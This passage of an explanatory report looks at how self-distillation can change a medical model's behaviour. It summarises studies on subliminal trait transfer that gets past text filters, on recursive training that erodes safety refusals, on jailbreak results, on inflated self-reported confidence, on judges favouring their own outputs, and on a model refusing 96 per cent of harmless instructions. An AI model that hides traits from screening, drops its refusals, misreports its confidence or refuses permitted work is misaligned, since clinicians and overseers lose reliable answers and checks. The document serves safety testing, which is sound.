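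A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the original model shows a trait in 20 per cent of its answers and the seed model in 40 per cent. If DPO reaches its ideal solution with β = 1, then

new odds = odds of the model being trained × (latest model's odds / original model's odds).

| Cycle | SFT that copies perfectly | DPO, weights carried over | DPO, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 40% | 40% | 40% |
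| 1 | 40% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 93% | 40% |

A restart makes DPO equivalent to copying in this case, but with a smaller β, ideal training would strengthen the trait even after a restart. The calculation therefore explains only part of the result.

#### What this means for a domain pipeline

The results are reassuring for a hospital that trains a fresh copy of its model on each new batch of answers. They are weaker evidence about on-policy self-distillation, because Roe and colleagues did not train on a teacher's word probabilities. Roe and colleagues also did not filter the answers. A filter that consistently favours confident or agreeable answers may push the model in the same direction every round, much as the DPO preferences did.

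The experiments were small, with 12 test questions per trait. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a political bias did grow when GPT-2 was repeatedly trained on its own articles. The riskiest design is probably repeating DPO on the model's own judgements without resetting the weights, as can happen with self-rewarding models.

Self-distillation can also weaken a trait. Banks and Huang, in *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation*, started with a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data. Ten rounds of Simple Self-Distillation reduced its rate of misaligned answers by a relative 23 per cent.

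### Subliminal learning

The models in those experiments expressed their traits openly in the training text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass through text that seems to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
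2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

#### Why a shared starting model matters

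Cloud and colleagues proved that when a teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher's behaviour. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how imitation can also transfer a trait. Its output on number tasks is a + b, its preference for cats is b, and both weights start at 0.

Suppose the cat training changes the teacher's weights to a = 1 and b = 2, so its number output becomes 3. A student that starts from the same model and learns to output 3 raises both weights equally, to 1.5. Its liking for cats rises from 0 to 1.5, although it trained only on numbers. If the student started from a different model, its number output might be a − b. Learning to output 3 would then change the weights to 1.5 and −1.5, and its liking for cats would fall.

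*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires a shared starting model, because both models need the same internal links between a bias and its effect on the numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer can occur without a shared starting model but is much stronger with one. They trained small Pythia models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97 per cent of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained with their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points.

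#### Limits and later replications

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it depended on the size of the LoRA module and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with an empty one. The untrained model did so in 8.9 per cent.

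However, Tang and colleagues saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a very small model, so a hospital should not rely on full fine-tuning to prevent transfer.

They also found the transfer in on-policy distillation. They screened the student's text for mentions of the favourite animal, but the teacher could still give the animal's name a higher probability at each position. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not always eliminate it. Checking the training text is therefore not enough to prevent the transfer when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

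A teacher model can also pass traits to a student through ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher with a hidden preference. Two of the five traits transferred strongly, two transferred weakly, and one showed no significant effect. Pipelines that use a model to rewrite documents or curated answers could therefore pass on that model's traits.

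Vo, Nguyen and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). In each of three chains, every generation was a fresh copy of the same model, trained only on number sequences from the previous one. The seed models mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 56 per cent and the tenth generation in 21 per cent. With an empty system prompt, the last generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activations still showed a shift in the seed models' direction. A test with the wrong prompt can therefore miss a trait that appears in normal use. The three chains may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the seed models for producing many usable number sequences.

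#### The consequence for self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher and student share a starting model, which favours subliminal transfer. But a teacher that is an unaltered copy of the student has no new traits to pass on. The risk comes from whatever makes the teacher different, such as its prompt or earlier fine-tuning.

If the hospital's prompt tells the teacher to favour drugs that the hospital keeps in stock, the student might learn that preference even after the hospital removes every answer that names those drugs. The size of this risk is unknown, because most of the evidence concerns preferences for animals and none of these experiments tested preferences for drugs. A sensible precaution is to keep the prompt neutral and review it as carefully as the training data.

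### Safety training

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even if the new data are harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K, which contains only school mathematics problems.

#### Rewriting the curated answers

Yang, Pang and colleagues tested whether having a model rewrite curated answers in its own words protects both its refusals and its general ability. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on each dataset's original answers and, separately, on its own rewritten versions. They then gave the trained models harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak (added text designed to defeat safety training).

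| Training data | Safe answers, original text (%) | Safe answers, rewritten text (%) | Safe under jailbreak, original text (%) | Safe under jailbreak, rewritten text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.1 | 87.1 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 96.7 | 97.9 | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 86.5 | 96.2 | 52.7 | 86.2 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 81.7 | 96.4 | 26.5 | 72.7 |

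Before training, the model gave safe answers to 99.8 per cent of the plain requests and 88.9 per cent of the jailbreaks. Rewriting helped with every dataset, but it did not fully restore safety on the plain requests. It helped least with mathematics, possibly because the method kept the original solution whenever the rewritten one reached a different answer, so the model had not written all of the training text. The test identified safe answers by searching for keywords, which is a crude measure.

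#### When self-distillation erodes refusals

Training a model on its own text does not guarantee that it stays safe over repeated updates. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models on their own responses to 20 harmful prompts that they initially refused or answered safely. The teacher model also received a short, harmless remark, and after each update the new model became the next teacher.

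The models gradually stopped refusing. On a separate set of 440 unsafe questions, the share that Qwen3 14B answered rose from 31 to as much as 97 per cent, and the share for Phi-4 14B rose from 26 to 94 per cent. These figures are for off-policy training, in which the teacher writes the text. On-policy training generally did less damage, but still a lot. Larger models lost more of their safety training than smaller ones. Performance on mathematics and instruction following held up, so testing those skills would not have revealed the change.

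Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the remark slightly changes the teacher's first few words and that repeated training amplifies the change. In their measurements, the trained models differed from the original mainly at the start of their answers, which often determines whether the model refuses.

The experiment shows a possible risk for a medical pipeline more than a likely outcome. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report each model near its least safe point, before its output broke down. In their early trials, training on randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause the problem, though some specially selected harmless prompts did. Mixing random harmless prompts with the harmful ones gave no protection. A hospital that takes its questions from real conversations should therefore look for requests the model refuses and keep them out of ordinary training rounds.

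Some of those requests will be legitimate. For example, a toxicologist may need to know the lethal dose of a drug, which a general chat model may decline to give. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that training a model to answer harmless questions it used to refuse can also make it comply with harmful ones. The hospital may still want to train its model to answer the harmless questions, but it should then test again whether the model refuses harmful ones.

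#### Evidence from medical models

Medical specialisation does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as "The emergency alarm panel is sounding. Ignore it." Seven of the medical models violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts, and the overall difference was not significant. The direction of the difference varied between model families, so a hospital cannot assume that specialisation has made its own model either safer or less safe.

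These models had different kinds of medical training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of self-distillation. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning, general safety training and separate safety filters each failed in different ways on high-risk medical requests. It recommends safety tests designed for medicine, because general tests can miss these failures.

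#### Using self-distillation to restore safety

The model can also write its own safety training data. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model is told that a request is harmful and that it should refuse. A separate guard model filters the responses, and the model then trains on the accepted refusals together with ordinary answers to harmless requests. This preserves its style of reasoning better than training it on another model's refusals.

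*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the on-policy version, in which a frozen teacher with safety guidance in its prompt scores the student's own attempts. With the same data, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on stored text from the same model or learning from a different teacher. Small models improved the most, which suits a hospital with limited hardware.

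Like the method that eroded refusals, this one trains a student to behave as though extra text were in its prompt. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried adding a remark to the teacher's prompt that asked the model not to help, and compliance fell or stayed about the same. The content of the teacher's prompt therefore matters at least as much as who wrote the training text.

### Overconfidence

Training with hints can suppress expressions of doubt and also affect the confidence a model reports. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to give a confidence score with each answer before and after SDFT. The last column shows how often a correct answer received a strictly higher score than a wrong one.

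| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Correct answer rated higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0 → 49.1 | 89.7 → 97.2 | 31 → 39 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7 → 67.6 | 97.1 → 99.6 | 40 → 9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, science | 33.8 → 45.2 | 83.1 → 88.2 | 49 → 40 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tool use | 54.4 → 67.6 | 91.1 → 98.1 | 35 → 50 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all four cases because accuracy rose more than confidence, although the paper's text describes the gap as widening. The models were badly overconfident before training and remained so. The clearest damage was in Qwen's tool use, where nearly every answer received almost full confidence, so the confidence score no longer helped to identify mistakes.

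As with expressions of doubt, the student copies the certainty of a teacher that has the answer in its prompt. The proposed remedy replaces the confidence score in the training text with the student's own success rate. If the student answers a question correctly in three of eight attempts, it learns to report a confidence of about 0.38. For Qwen's tool use, this brought average confidence to within one point of accuracy without reducing accuracy. Like SDPO, the method needs a way to check the attempts. Using agreement between attempts instead would make the model confident in errors it makes consistently.

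### Models that favour their own answers

Many pipelines use a language model to judge quality, and such judges often prefer their own outputs to those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls this self-preference a direct threat to the validity of model-based evaluation. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites evidence that the bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing, and experiments in which the bias grew as models repeatedly refined their answers.

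The size and direction of the bias vary. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings, and the difference ranged from −38 to +90 per cent on one test, which means some models underrate their own work.

A bias towards one model over others cannot affect a filter's choice when all the answers come from that model. The bias matters more if the hospital asks the model to choose between its own answer and a clinician's, or to judge whether its new version is better than a competing model. For these comparisons, the hospital should use clinicians or a judge from another model family, and hide which model wrote each answer.

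### Testing behaviour after each round

The hospital should test behaviour as well as medical accuracy after every round, using the original model as the baseline. A useful set of tests would include:

- harmful requests, both general and medical, with some jailbreaks;
- legitimate questions that sound dangerous, such as those about overdoses;
- questions in which the user states something false, to see whether the model agrees;
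- questions the model cannot answer from the information given, to see whether it admits this;
- a confidence score for each answer on the ordinary medical test.

Refusal tests should include legitimate questions because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. When Nakao and Takemoto added a safety reminder to the prompt of one small medical model, its refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0 to 96.3 per cent.

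The hospital should run the tests both with and without the system prompt its staff will use, since a trait may appear in only one of these settings. It also needs enough questions to detect uncommon failures. If a model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be about 3 per cent. If the new model behaves worse than the old one, the hospital should reject it even if it scores higher on medical questions.
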